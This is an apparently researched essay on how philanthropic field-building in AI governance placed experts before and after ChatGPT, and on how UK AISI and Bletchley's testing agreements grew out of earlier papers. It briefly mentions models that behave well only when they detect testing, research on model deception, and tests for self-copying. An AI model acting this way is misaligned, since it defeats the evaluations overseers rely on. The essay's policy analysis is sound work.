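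These officials influenced policy before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2022, less than eight weeks before its release, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits Chhabra with leading the development of American export control policy, and the Examiner quotes the news site Semafor calling Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports. Both men plainly had a part in it, though profiles tend to be generous in assigning credit. Their opportunity came from existing concern about China and had little to do with any sudden alarm about AI.

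It is less clear whether this was the influence the funder had hoped for. Danzig had warned against mistaking a technological lead for security, and chip controls are largely a way to keep a lead. Buchanan told Legal Tech News that he wanted the United States to have certain military and intelligence uses of AI before China did. He also told the Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to make the technology safe. An official can want both, and slowing a rival might even make it easier to be careful. But a grant that helps an expert into office does not determine what the expert will do there, so premise 6 of the argument, that the advice will lead to better decisions, needs separate evidence.

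### A research centre in Oxford

GovAI, founded by Dafoe, was far smaller and more academic. It dates its work from 2016, while EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* says it was founded in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel, who became acting director when GovAI left the university in 2021, wrote in that year's report that it was "building a global research community" to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, the aim had become to help "key institutions make better decisions" by advising them and training people they could hire.

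GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to cover the next few years. The larger of Open Philanthropy's two early grants was for research and what it called a "talent pipeline" to bring people into the field. Two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had together given more than $770,000 by July 2022. Much more came after ChatGPT, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists just under $10 million in grants from 2023 to February 2025.

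GovAI's main training scheme was a three-month fellowship in which people early in their careers carried out a research project and met others in the field (GovAI, *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up*, 2022). The first cohort had four people. GovAI doubled its intake from 12 fellows in 2022 to 24 in 2023, but this came too late to count as preparation for ChatGPT. The whole organisation had 25 people in May 2024.

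Former GovAI fellows took jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, at think tanks including RAND and the AI Now Institute, and at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. GovAI also ran one-year posts for "research scholars". One scholar from the first group went on to lead a team at the British think tank Demos, another headed a major project at RAND, and a third founded an organisation for talks between American and Chinese researchers. Two GovAI staff left for Anthropic. GovAI chose these examples and does not give the share of fellows who went into government.

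Its best example is Lennart Heim. He arrived as a winter fellow with little experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and specialised in control over computing hardware as a tool of AI policy. Within two years, according to GovAI, policymakers were regularly asking for his advice. He then left to lead a technical governance programme at RAND. One can argue that Chhabra would have been in place anyway, but it is hard to argue this about Heim.

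But Heim's career also counts against premise 4, that people who start when the window opens will be too late. He needed about two years. Somebody equally able who started when ChatGPT came out might have been ready by the end of 2024, too late for the executive order and Bletchley but early enough for a later window. Brundage had guessed in 2017 that newcomers to a field with so few people might rise very fast, and in this case he was right. A newcomer in 2022 could join an existing centre with supervisors and contacts, which the first people in the field did not have.

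### Fellowships for Washington

The Technology Policy Fellowship was the most direct attempt to put new people into American policy jobs. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people with and without policy experience, and offered fellows training, mentors and help finding a host in the Washington area for six or twelve months. Fifteen fellows started in the summer of 2022. The programme cost about $191,000 per fellow, including money for some of the hosts.

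Open Philanthropy's biographies of the fifteen fellows show ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Seven of the ten AI fellows went to think tanks. The other three went to the federal government: Lisa Einstein to the cybersecurity agency, Max Katz to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Julia Pan to a Senate subcommittee on space and science. They had been there for only a few months when ChatGPT came out.

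Some of the fellows had changed careers. Katz was an astrophysicist who had worked at the chip company Nvidia, helping the Department of Energy do research on its supercomputers, and Hadrien Pouget had done machine-learning research before a master's course in technology policy. Others already had policy experience. Joseph Keller had handled relations with Congress and federal agencies for the American Psychological Association, with AI among his subjects, and Krystal Jackson had been a fellow at CSET, where she returned. The money for fifteen placements therefore brought fewer than fifteen new people into policy, although a good placement can still help someone already in the field.

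The scheme led to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them for one or two years in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had written research papers with Dafoe and published with CSET. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* names Open Philanthropy as the first funder and describes the aim as a pipeline of public servants who understand technology. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a third-party database entry, lists $6.45 million to Horizon through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and $11.84 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, in 2023. Horizon was less than a year old when the window opened, so most of the work this money paid for came afterwards.

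*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. That is a good sign for a programme that wants people to stay. It is weaker evidence of how many would have entered without Horizon, since applicants to a policy fellowship usually want a policy career already.

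RAND also became a large training centre, but only after ChatGPT. In November 2022 Matheny had been in his job there for four months, and RAND's technology policy training programme did not yet exist. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for Matheny to spend as he chose, and he used it to start the programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Four later gifts, of $2.5 million, $5 million, $6 million and $2.5 million, bring the total for this kind of work to $32 million, and Open Philanthropy gave another $14 million for biosecurity.

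### What the strategy had not built

The field had few finished proposals. Looking back on 2023, GovAI, itself part of that field, wrote that governments and companies felt pressure to act but that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". Its 2021 report lists six works under law and policy, including a review of the American government's existing tools for influencing AI, by Jade Leung, Dafoe, Garfinkel and others. None is described as a draft law. Garfinkel wrote then that GovAI planned to explore doing more policy development in the coming year, which left little time before ChatGPT. The founders had deliberately prioritized people over plans, and Open Philanthropy's fear of early regulation is unlikely to have encouraged anyone at CSET to draft bills in 2020.

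Party politics was another weak point. The fellowship sent people to agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, but none of the fifteen went to a party organisation or an election campaign. This is partly because American tax law bars charities from taking part in campaigns. CSET called itself nonpartisan, but Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra all left it for the same Democratic administration. Its network in the executive branch was therefore vulnerable to a change of president, as Bowerman had warned political appointees would be.

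The network was also concentrated in a few places. The 2022 fellowship offered placements only around Washington, so it put nobody in a state government or a foreign capital. GovAI could easily reach British officials from Oxford but had no permanent team in Washington. In the spring of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, it was still hoping to hire "one or two policy researchers" there. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, 2025 was the first year it hosted groups in both Washington and London.

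## Four verdicts on the plan

People disagree about whether the plan worked after ChatGPT came out. Some think the preparation succeeded. Others think it won access without political support, so its gains were lost when the governments that granted them lost power. Critics complain that a narrow network with a common funder steered attention towards its own concerns. Still others think 2023 was a rehearsal and that preparation will prove useful in a later crisis.

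A person can hold more than one of these verdicts, believing, for example, that experts greatly improved the executive order and that it was bound to fall once Biden left. Each verdict depends on claims that evidence could contradict, and some of the people making those claims have a stake in the answer.

### Preparation paid off

Berger (2024), who runs Open Philanthropy, gave the main funder's view in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. He admitted that the amount of public interest in AI had surprised the organisation, though the technology had not. He wrote that many grantees had worked on AI risk for years and were "well-prepared to play important roles in the policy debate". He credited them with the one-sentence statement on extinction and with contributions to the Bletchley summit, the executive order and a first dialogue on AI safety between American and Chinese scientists.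 He thought that without Open Philanthropy's efforts, fewer people with AI experience would have been able to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act".

That last claim matters most because it is about what would have happened otherwise. The best argument for it is that a government that announces a taskforce in April and hosts a summit in November has no time to train its own specialists. Many of the people who understood frontier models in detail worked for the companies that made them, so a government with nobody else to ask would have had to trust what the companies said. If so, even a few dozen independent people who could read a technical paper and knew how a ministry works might have been worth years of grants.

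In mid-2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* for the sudden public interest. Several people replied that the community had done well. One credited "20 years of groundwork" for sympathetic press coverage, favourable polls and the millions the British government was spending on AI safety. Someone in Washington who knew ten to twenty people in AI policy there fairly well, and had met about a hundred more, said most had started before 2022. An employee of an AI company was less satisfied. They had expected the community to ask for more as it gradually convinced more people, and after such a sudden change they wished it had more "huge asks" ready.

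A commenter from the Center for AI Safety had seen the surge coming in 2022, partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party were getting anxious about AI. This researcher cut back on technical work to write for wider audiences, and held one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. The example supports the idea that preparing early helps, and also suggests that somebody who already knows the technology can get ready in about a year.

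The verdict needs four things to be true:

1. In 2023, governments wanted knowledge of frontier AI that their own staff did not have.
2. Prepared experts had that knowledge, and officials used it.
3. Nobody else could have supplied it as well in the time available.
4. Acting on their advice was better than acting later, or on someone else's advice.

If these claims are true, prepared people should have been in important posts within weeks or months of ChatGPT's release, and the policies should contain details from their earlier work. Countries with fewer such people should have moved more slowly or produced vaguer measures. The verdict would be weaker if civil servants had already drafted the main measures, or if newcomers to the subject did the same jobs equally well. The claim that the advice was better is the hardest to check, since officials can also act quickly on bad advice.

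Berger was grading his own organisation's grants, and almost any involvement counts as a contribution. But he did make a claim about speed, which historians can partly check against the dates.

### Access without political support

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the funder's early view of AI, and the field-building that went with it, "very prescient in hindsight". But he reported "less policy appetite for AI safety and security" in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required risk assessments, and the Senate's insight forums had produced little. Biden was president throughout 2024, so interest was already falling before the experts' hosts lost power. This suggests that bad luck in the election doesn't fully explain the trouble.

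Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argues in his series *An Activist View of AI Governance* that good policy ideas don't spread or get enacted on their own, and that without dedicated advocates they have "almost no chance of overcoming political opposition and political inertia". He estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate. He thinks this ratio is backwards, and that most of the research is too abstract to help in a political fight. Green-Lowe accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but he thinks AI governance has largely finished that stage. He could therefore agree with much of what Dafoe wrote in 2020 and still want the money to go to advocacy now.

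Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises a similar worry and suggests that a broader base "may be the only way" for the field to get what it wants.

The reasoning is that a minister risks little by listening to an expert while nobody objects. Once an industry or a rival party objects, the minister has to consider who would be angry if the policy were dropped, and an expert with no voters or donors behind them gives little reason to keep it. Companies are in a better position. The Substack writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending.

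The lack of campaigning was partly a choice. In the LessWrong thread, one person recalled a 2022 contest for short, persuasive statements about AI risk, which many forum users disliked because it seemed too political. Another thought this attitude had discouraged the kind of advocacy that many users later wanted.

This verdict rests on three claims: access depended on a few leaders, nobody with votes or money would punish their successors for dropping the policies, and the field could have won support from such people if it had tried. The third claim is the weakest. Climate policy has had a large popular movement for decades, yet the United States has left the Paris agreement twice. Earlier campaigning might also have turned AI safety into a party issue sooner.

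If the verdict is right, measures that a leader could adopt alone should disappear soon after that leader leaves office, while those with backing from companies, security officials or the other party should last. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so both countries offer a test. An institute that kept its staff and its work under new leaders, with no popular movement behind it, would count against the verdict. Green-Lowe has a stake in this too, since he proposes more money for the kind of organisation he ran.

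### A narrow network with a common funder

In the headline of its article on Buchanan's hiring, the Washington Examiner charged that a "tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy". Berger acknowledged in 2024 that some people thought his organisation had an "undue influence" on the debate.

This complaint can be right without anyone being dishonest. A funder that pays for think-tank reports, fellows in congressional offices and the training of new researchers can affect which problems officials hear about, even if every report is accurate. It can also choose people partly for their concerns. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists among its aims supporting "highly capable individuals with a passion for increasing the odds" that transformative AI brings lasting benefits. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial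 revolution did.

Berger welcomed hard questions about the funder's role and said he wanted more donors to enter the field. He also said that his staff and grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophic risks are and what to do about them. One of his examples was a pair of papers on whether AI models could help people make dangerous pathogens. One found that the models could help people with little training, while the other, from RAND, found that current models did not increase the risk. This disagreement is real, but it doesn't answer the critics very well. Their complaint is that the network chose the questions, and both papers addressed the same question even though they reached different answers.

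A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute recalled in the LessWrong thread that colleagues there had discussed a related problem around 2019, the growing hostility between "AI safety" researchers and "AI ethics" researchers, who studied subjects such as bias and discrimination. This person expected the hostility to get worse once AI risk became a mainstream subject, and proposed that the two groups attend each other's conferences and write papers in each other's terms, but nobody had time. The commenter still thinks the institute's other work was more valuable. That may be true, but the prepared experts went into 2023 without many of the allies they could have had.

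The critics' argument has three factual premises:

1. People with this funder's support held a large share of the advisory jobs.
2. They shared a view of which risks mattered most.
3. Governments therefore gave those risks more time, and other problems less.

Someone could accept all three and be delighted, because many of the grants were meant to get governments to take neglected risks seriously. So a critic has to add a judgement, perhaps that biased decisions and lost jobs deserved the time more, or that no private donor should have so much say, whatever the worst problem is. The complaint about donors would remain even if the experts were proved right about the danger.

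If the network steered attention, catastrophic risk should take up far more of the official record from 2023 than it did of the 63 earlier documents that Schiff read, especially in offices where the network had people. A rise alone would prove little, because ChatGPT's arrival could also have caused it. The verdict would be doubtful if officials with no ties to the network had pressed the same concerns, or if the policies of 2023 devoted as much space to bias, jobs and privacy as earlier ones had.

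Every appointment Berger can count as a success also supports his critics' case, because both arguments depend on the experts having had influence. The two sides disagree about whether that influence was good.

### 2023 as a rehearsal

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026) make the fullest case for preparing before a crisis happens. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, they say they think that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international bodies and the power of private companies make a binding agreement on frontier AI close to impossible for now. Rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, such as a financial crash set off by AI failures, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system.

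They compared the responses to three earlier crises, using interviews and published work. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 acted quickly because they already existed, they understood how the damage was spreading, and all the major economies faced the crisis at once. WannaCry, malicious software that demanded ransoms, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Technical experts could work together on the response outside ordinary diplomacy.

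COVID-19 is the counterexample. It was urgent and global, but governments argued over its origins, expert advice became political, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic left "little or no durable international architecture" for similar threats.

From these cases they infer that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm hits all the major powers about equally, experts in the field already have authority, and a body already exists to coordinate the response. ChatGPT's release met these conditions poorly. It caused no shared harm, for instance. If they are right, 2023 was a poor guide to what prepared experts can achieve.

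Their recommendations go well beyond training people. Diplomats would draft treaties in advance, fixing the scope and main duties but including separate parts that governments could choose from to suit the crisis. Agreed "red lines" would define unacceptable risks and the procedures that start when someone crosses a line. AI safety institutes would continue to advise but would also get formal powers and money to respond to emergencies. Engineers would build ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model. Governments would open confidential channels to each other and get better information from companies, and officials would work out how to explain an AI crisis without spreading panic.

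The treaty proposal resembles the compromise between Dafoe and Friedman. Wilkinson and colleagues cite as precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. A full American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments supported it, and no sudden disaster produced the agreement. Kigali is therefore better evidence for drafting early than for expecting a crisis to help.

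Three crises are also a small sample, and the cases are easier to tell apart in hindsight. The WHO existed in 2020 and had an emergency committee. Wilkinson and colleagues reply, fairly, that it was already weak. But anyone using the theory needs to decide before a crisis whether an institution is strong enough, because otherwise every failure can count as proof that it wasn't.

80,000 Hours draws a more encouraging lesson from the pandemic. In its longer guide of November 2025, *The US AI policy landscape*, it writes that COVID-19 turned biosecurity specialists into "go-to advisors trusted with major decisions almost overnight". Both accounts may be true, since the response to a crisis can go badly even when experts gain access.

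80,000 Hours repeated its advice more briefly in February 2026, in *Many AI policy careers won't matter*. It told readers to "be ready for policy windows" by building expertise and connections, and to become the person officials consult when a subject starts to gain political attention. Bowerman could have written most of this in 2019. The main change is the greater urgency. 80,000 Hours now warns people who expect the key decisions within a few years against PhDs and other long qualifications, and the November guide suggests congressional jobs, where someone with only a bachelor's degree may rise quickly. The charity still says that people who switch after a window opens may be too late, but it now recommends spending less time on preparation.

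gabsherm applies the same idea to advocates outside government, with three American examples. The bank rescue of 2008 largely followed a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of 2020 became public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

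These examples are less encouraging for outsiders than they look. gabsherm concedes that all three laws came from relationships inside government. The cyber law also passed more than a year after the hack, long enough for a newcomer to write a proposal. The PATRIOT Act shows that a crisis can help anyone who has a draft ready, and after an AI disaster that could as easily be a company or an intelligence agency as a safety researcher.

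gabsherm wants advocates to compete by building relationships with congressional staff, circulating short proposals in advance and settling on clear definitions of the problem. "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing," gabsherm writes. GovAI had complained in its report on 2023 that there were too few concrete proposals. If both are right, the field has since developed some of the proposals that the events of 2023 showed it needed.

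Coefficient Giving, the main funder, is spending as though the most important decisions are still ahead. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Part of its reasoning is the old argument for preparation, that organisations need time to hire and plan. It has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

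The year 2023 was a rehearsal only if a more important window opens while there is still time to act, if the people, institutes and drafts left over from 2023 are still usable then, and if whoever is in power wants them. Durability therefore matters more than it may seem. Wilkinson and colleagues think that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch", so an institute that closes between crises is a loss even if its first policies achieved little.

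If the verdict is right, prepared experts should gain access faster in the next window than they did in 2023, bring more detailed texts and get more of them into law. The renewed attention of 2026 is an early chance to check. Officials turning elsewhere for advice, or using nothing that 2023 left behind, would count against the verdict. People who hold this view should say in advance what would change their minds, because otherwise they can explain away every disappointing window as preparation for the next.

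### A test of influence

Much of the disagreement depends on whether particular experts changed particular decisions. Four questions help to settle this:

1. Was the expert in post before the decision? Someone who arrived afterwards may have affected how officials carried it out, but cannot have caused it.
2. Does the text follow earlier work? A distinctive number, definition or procedure is good evidence. A general call for testing is not, because such calls predate ChatGPT.
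3. Do the deciders say so? A minister who credits an adviser is a better witness than the adviser or the adviser's funder.
4. Was another route likely? Civil servants, companies or other academics might have brought about much the same result.

The question about other routes is the hardest, since answering it means guessing at events that never happened.

In 2023 GovAI published a survey of experts on how companies developing advanced AI should manage its risks. The survey found wide agreement on a range of measures, and GovAI says the results reached many policymakers in the EU and Britain. This shows that officials received the work, but crediting the survey with a policy would require a passage in the policy that follows it closely or an official who says it mattered.

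The test will miss some influence. The AI company employee in the LessWrong thread had planned to advise decision-makers in private, thought the plan had gone well, and warned that there would be little public evidence of it. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that an expert had no effect, but it is no reason to assume an effect either. The test also cannot show whether the influence was good, which Berger and his critics disagree about.

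The table shows what each verdict would lead one to expect on the five main points of dispute.

| Disputed question | Preparation paid off | Access without support | A narrow network | 2023 as a rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence in Britain | Prepared people did jobs that nobody else could have done in time | They got in because one prime minister wanted them | They turned a broad subject towards catastrophic risk | They built something that a later crisis can use |
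| Influence in the United States | They made the executive order quicker and more precise | They influenced the White House but not Congress | A few people with a common funder had too much say | They learned how to turn research into rules |
| Durability | The most useful work continues under new leaders | Measures fall when their sponsors leave | Opponents can attack policies by pointing to who paid for the advice | People, drafts and institutes survive for the next window |
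| Credibility | Officials trusted the experts because their advice was good | Trust among officials did not bring support from voters | Shared funding damaged trust, even in sound advice | Experts have time to repair their standing |
| The right crisis | Yes, since a window opened and they used it | It hardly matters, because gains without support will fade | A crisis without victims let the network define the problem | No, since the main test will come with serious harm |

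## Did prepared experts shape the British response?

In June 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's new taskforce on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, then employed one researcher who had worked on frontier AI. By early November the government had a research team, eleven partner organisations and an institute meant to be permanent. If prepared experts made a difference anywhere in 2023, it should be visible in how Britain built this capacity so quickly.

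### A start-up inside government

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, when Hogarth published its first progress report (2023). He called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", though it followed the same Treasury spending rules as the rest of DSIT. He reported jointly to Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary.

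The lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join after Donelan recruited him in April. He had three years' experience of frontier AI, and Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of such experience. The total reached 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by 30 October, the date of the second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, put it at 168 in January and counted 23 technical researchers. If those two figures cover the same people, the researchers averaged about seven years each, so a typical recruit had started well before ChatGPT.

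The first recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. It also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a family doctor. Ollie Ilott, a senior aide from Sunak's private office, came to run the civil service side. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, presumably meaning the speed with which Groves built the atomic bomb.

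Outside partners did much of the early testing. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit team that had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Others included RAND, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people.

Most of these people were machine-learning researchers, whereas the career guides had mainly prepared people for policy jobs. Hogarth called persuading researchers to join the government his hardest task, since companies paid far more. On a trip to the San Francisco area, he found that people he had never heard from were urging colleagues to join and using their goodwill with company leaders to help the Taskforce. A well-connected field can provide this kind of help, which is rarely documented.

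Jade Leung fits the preparation strategy best. She had finished an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance by 2019. She had also co-written GovAI's review of the American government's tools and led governance work at OpenAI before Hogarth announced her appointment on 30 October and recommended the thesis to his readers. By May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer, and she later became the prime minister's AI adviser.

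In November the Taskforce became UK AISI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The safety research moved to the institute, and DSIT kept the Taskforce's two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities.

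### From a 2021 paper to Bletchley

The institute's main idea, that a government should be able to measure AI systems for itself, was published fifteen months before ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that officials learned about AI too slowly, by calling in experts when something surprised them. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic. They pointed out that governments already track inflation and traffic, and that AI research produces plenty of data officials could use in the same way.

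One of their examples was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred such systems and found similar disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continually. They also wanted officials to track how much computing power developers were using, as an early warning of powerful new systems.

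They thought governments should run the core of this work, partly because staff who could test AI would end up advising other departments, though outside researchers could do some of the testing. They advised starting with small pilot projects tied to a clear policy need, since a new measurement body might otherwise produce figures that no decision depended on. Without something like this, they predicted, AI would keep surprising policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

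In a footnote, the proposal recommended that governments look at what was commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get. A government that followed this advice would have tested GPT-4 no earlier than the day it went on sale.

By 2023 both had moved on from this. In May they and 19 co-authors, including Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung, Bengio and Christiano, published a paper on testing AI models (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run, keep testing during the run, and test again before and after release. Outside researchers and auditors would also get access. A bad enough result would delay the training or stop the release.

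Shevlane and colleagues cited the 2021 paper when they advised policymakers to track dangerous capabilities. They also suggested that governments could require external audits of the most capable models and make clear in regulation that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. They acknowledged that a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and that good test results can make people overconfident.

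The institute took something from each paper:

| | 2021 proposal | 2023 paper | UK AISI in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Mostly systems on the market, plus trends in published research | Frontier models, from training onwards | The most advanced models, before and after release |
| Who tests | Government, with outside help | Developers, outside researchers and auditors | A government institute, with partners |
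| Access | The same as a customer's | Deeper access from developers | Early access that companies volunteer |
| After a bad result | Officials are better informed | Training or release may stop | Officials and companies are better informed |

The institute's permanent staff inside government came from the 2021 proposal, and its tests for dangerous capabilities before release came from the 2023 paper. The government did not adopt the proposed power to stop a release. DSIT wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

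The Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November gave this arrangement some international backing. By Hogarth's count, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI on the first day. A smaller group discussed testing on the second day, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the agreed outcome. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with the leading American AI companies and the French company Mistral, but China did not.

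The wording is loose. The participants "recognised the importance of" working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models "developed within their countries", which was awkward for Britain because most of the companies were American. No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. The UK government used firmer language in its own summary of the summit, writing that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release.

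### Who shaped the decisions

The test of influence gives different answers for the decision to create the Taskforce and for the decisions about what it should do.

The timing makes it hard to credit the experts with the creation of the Taskforce, which the government announced on 24 April. Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May, Hogarth joined in June and Leung in October. Only Rajkumar, who joined sometime in April, may have been in post early enough. The paper's ideas were circulating before the announcement, because Leung and others had run a workshop on dangerous-capability tests in February. But nothing in the Taskforce's own reports connects that workshop to the £100 million.

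There is a much stronger case that prepared experts shaped what the Taskforce did with the money. Its original mission covered public services and British industry as well as safety, but by September Hogarth was describing a team whose purpose was to evaluate risk. Four of the 2023 paper's authors had roles in the Taskforce before the summit: Bengio and Christiano on the advisory board, Leung on the staff, and Divya Siddarth on secondment from a partner organisation. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, and DSIT's plans for the institute's first tests cover six of them, including cyberattacks and a model copying itself without human help. Both documents use the phrase "weapons acquisition" for one of the six. The institute also planned to study bias, privacy and effects on democracy, which the paper mostly did not cover.

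Hogarth also wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" of the British government on AI safety. Hogarth was a colleague, so he was not neutral, but he was in a good position to know. Rajkumar is an awkward example for the preparation strategy because he had been in the field for three years and was still a student. His influence suggests that a government with nobody else to ask will listen to someone quite junior.

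The link to the 2021 paper is weaker. Whittlestone and Clark had worried about companies that "mark their own work", and at Bletchley Sunak said, as Rappler reported, that companies shouldn't "mark their own homework". The phrase is common in Britain, so the similarity is very little evidence of influence. None of Hogarth's four progress reports mentions the paper.

The better evidence concerns Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and commented on drafts of the 2021 paper. That August he interviewed both authors for nearly two hours on his podcast, in Thoughts in Between's *Jess Whittlestone & Jack Clark* (2021), and he recommended the conversation in his newsletter. In 2023 Sunak made him one of his two representatives for the summit, and he became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. So one of the people closest to the prime minister on this subject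 had known the proposal in detail for two years. This doesn't show whether he urged it on anyone in government before April.

This makes it hard to treat Clifford and Hogarth simply as a rival explanation. Neither had followed the route in the career guides. They came from investment and start-ups, and they reached the prime minister faster than most researchers could hope to. They also did work researchers were poorly placed to do. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had spent time in Beijing before the summit and had found officials and companies there readier to talk than anyone expected. But they relied for the technical content on people who had been working on it for years. They seem to have promoted other people's proposals, unlike Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who promote their own.

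Sunak's personal interest is the best explanation for the speed of the response. He hosted the summit, gave up a senior aide, Ilott, to the Taskforce and, just before the summit, published a paper on AI risks that drew on previously classified material. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) credits the overall strategy to him and Donelan. That credit is weak evidence, because Hogarth worked for them both. Giving up Ilott is stronger evidence, because losing such an aide is a real loss for a prime minister. Sunak's interest doesn't explain why he got an institute that tests models, since it could also have led to a national chatbot, a licensing law or a large research grant.

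The company chiefs had a different kind of influence. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. The government had announced the Taskforce a month earlier, so the meeting can't explain its creation, but it could help explain the companies' promise in June to give the Taskforce early access to their models. Company staff also helped develop the idea itself. Thirteen of the 2023 paper's 21 authors worked for those three firms, and Clark helped write both papers while at Anthropic, so expert influence and company influence partly overlapped. Voluntary testing also suited developers better than a licensing law would have.

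Britain might well have set up a way to monitor AI without any of these people. NIST had been testing facial recognition for years, and in July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) separately argued for government monitoring, with a chapter on general-purpose models. It seems much less likely that a British ministry would have been planning tests for self-copying AI by the autumn without them, because hardly anyone outside the AI companies had ever run such a test.

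The experts probably didn't give Sunak his interest in AI, but they decided much of what his money paid for. This supports the claim that officials in a hurry turn to people who already have expertise. It offers less support for long preparation in policy careers, since the people with the best access were two investors and a PhD student.

### Access promised and access given

The institute's tests depended on companies letting it in. The public record of that access runs as follows:

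| Date | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Several large AI companies promise the Taskforce "early and deeper access" |
| October 2023 | The Taskforce is still working with them to secure it |
| November 2023 | DSIT plans to seek the same access for the new institute |
| February 2024 | Hogarth reports that testing before release has begun |
| May 2024 | The institute says it tested a frontier model before release, but doesn't name it |
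| November 2024 | The institute publishes a joint test with its American counterpart of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| December 2024 | The two institutes publish a joint test of OpenAI's o1 |

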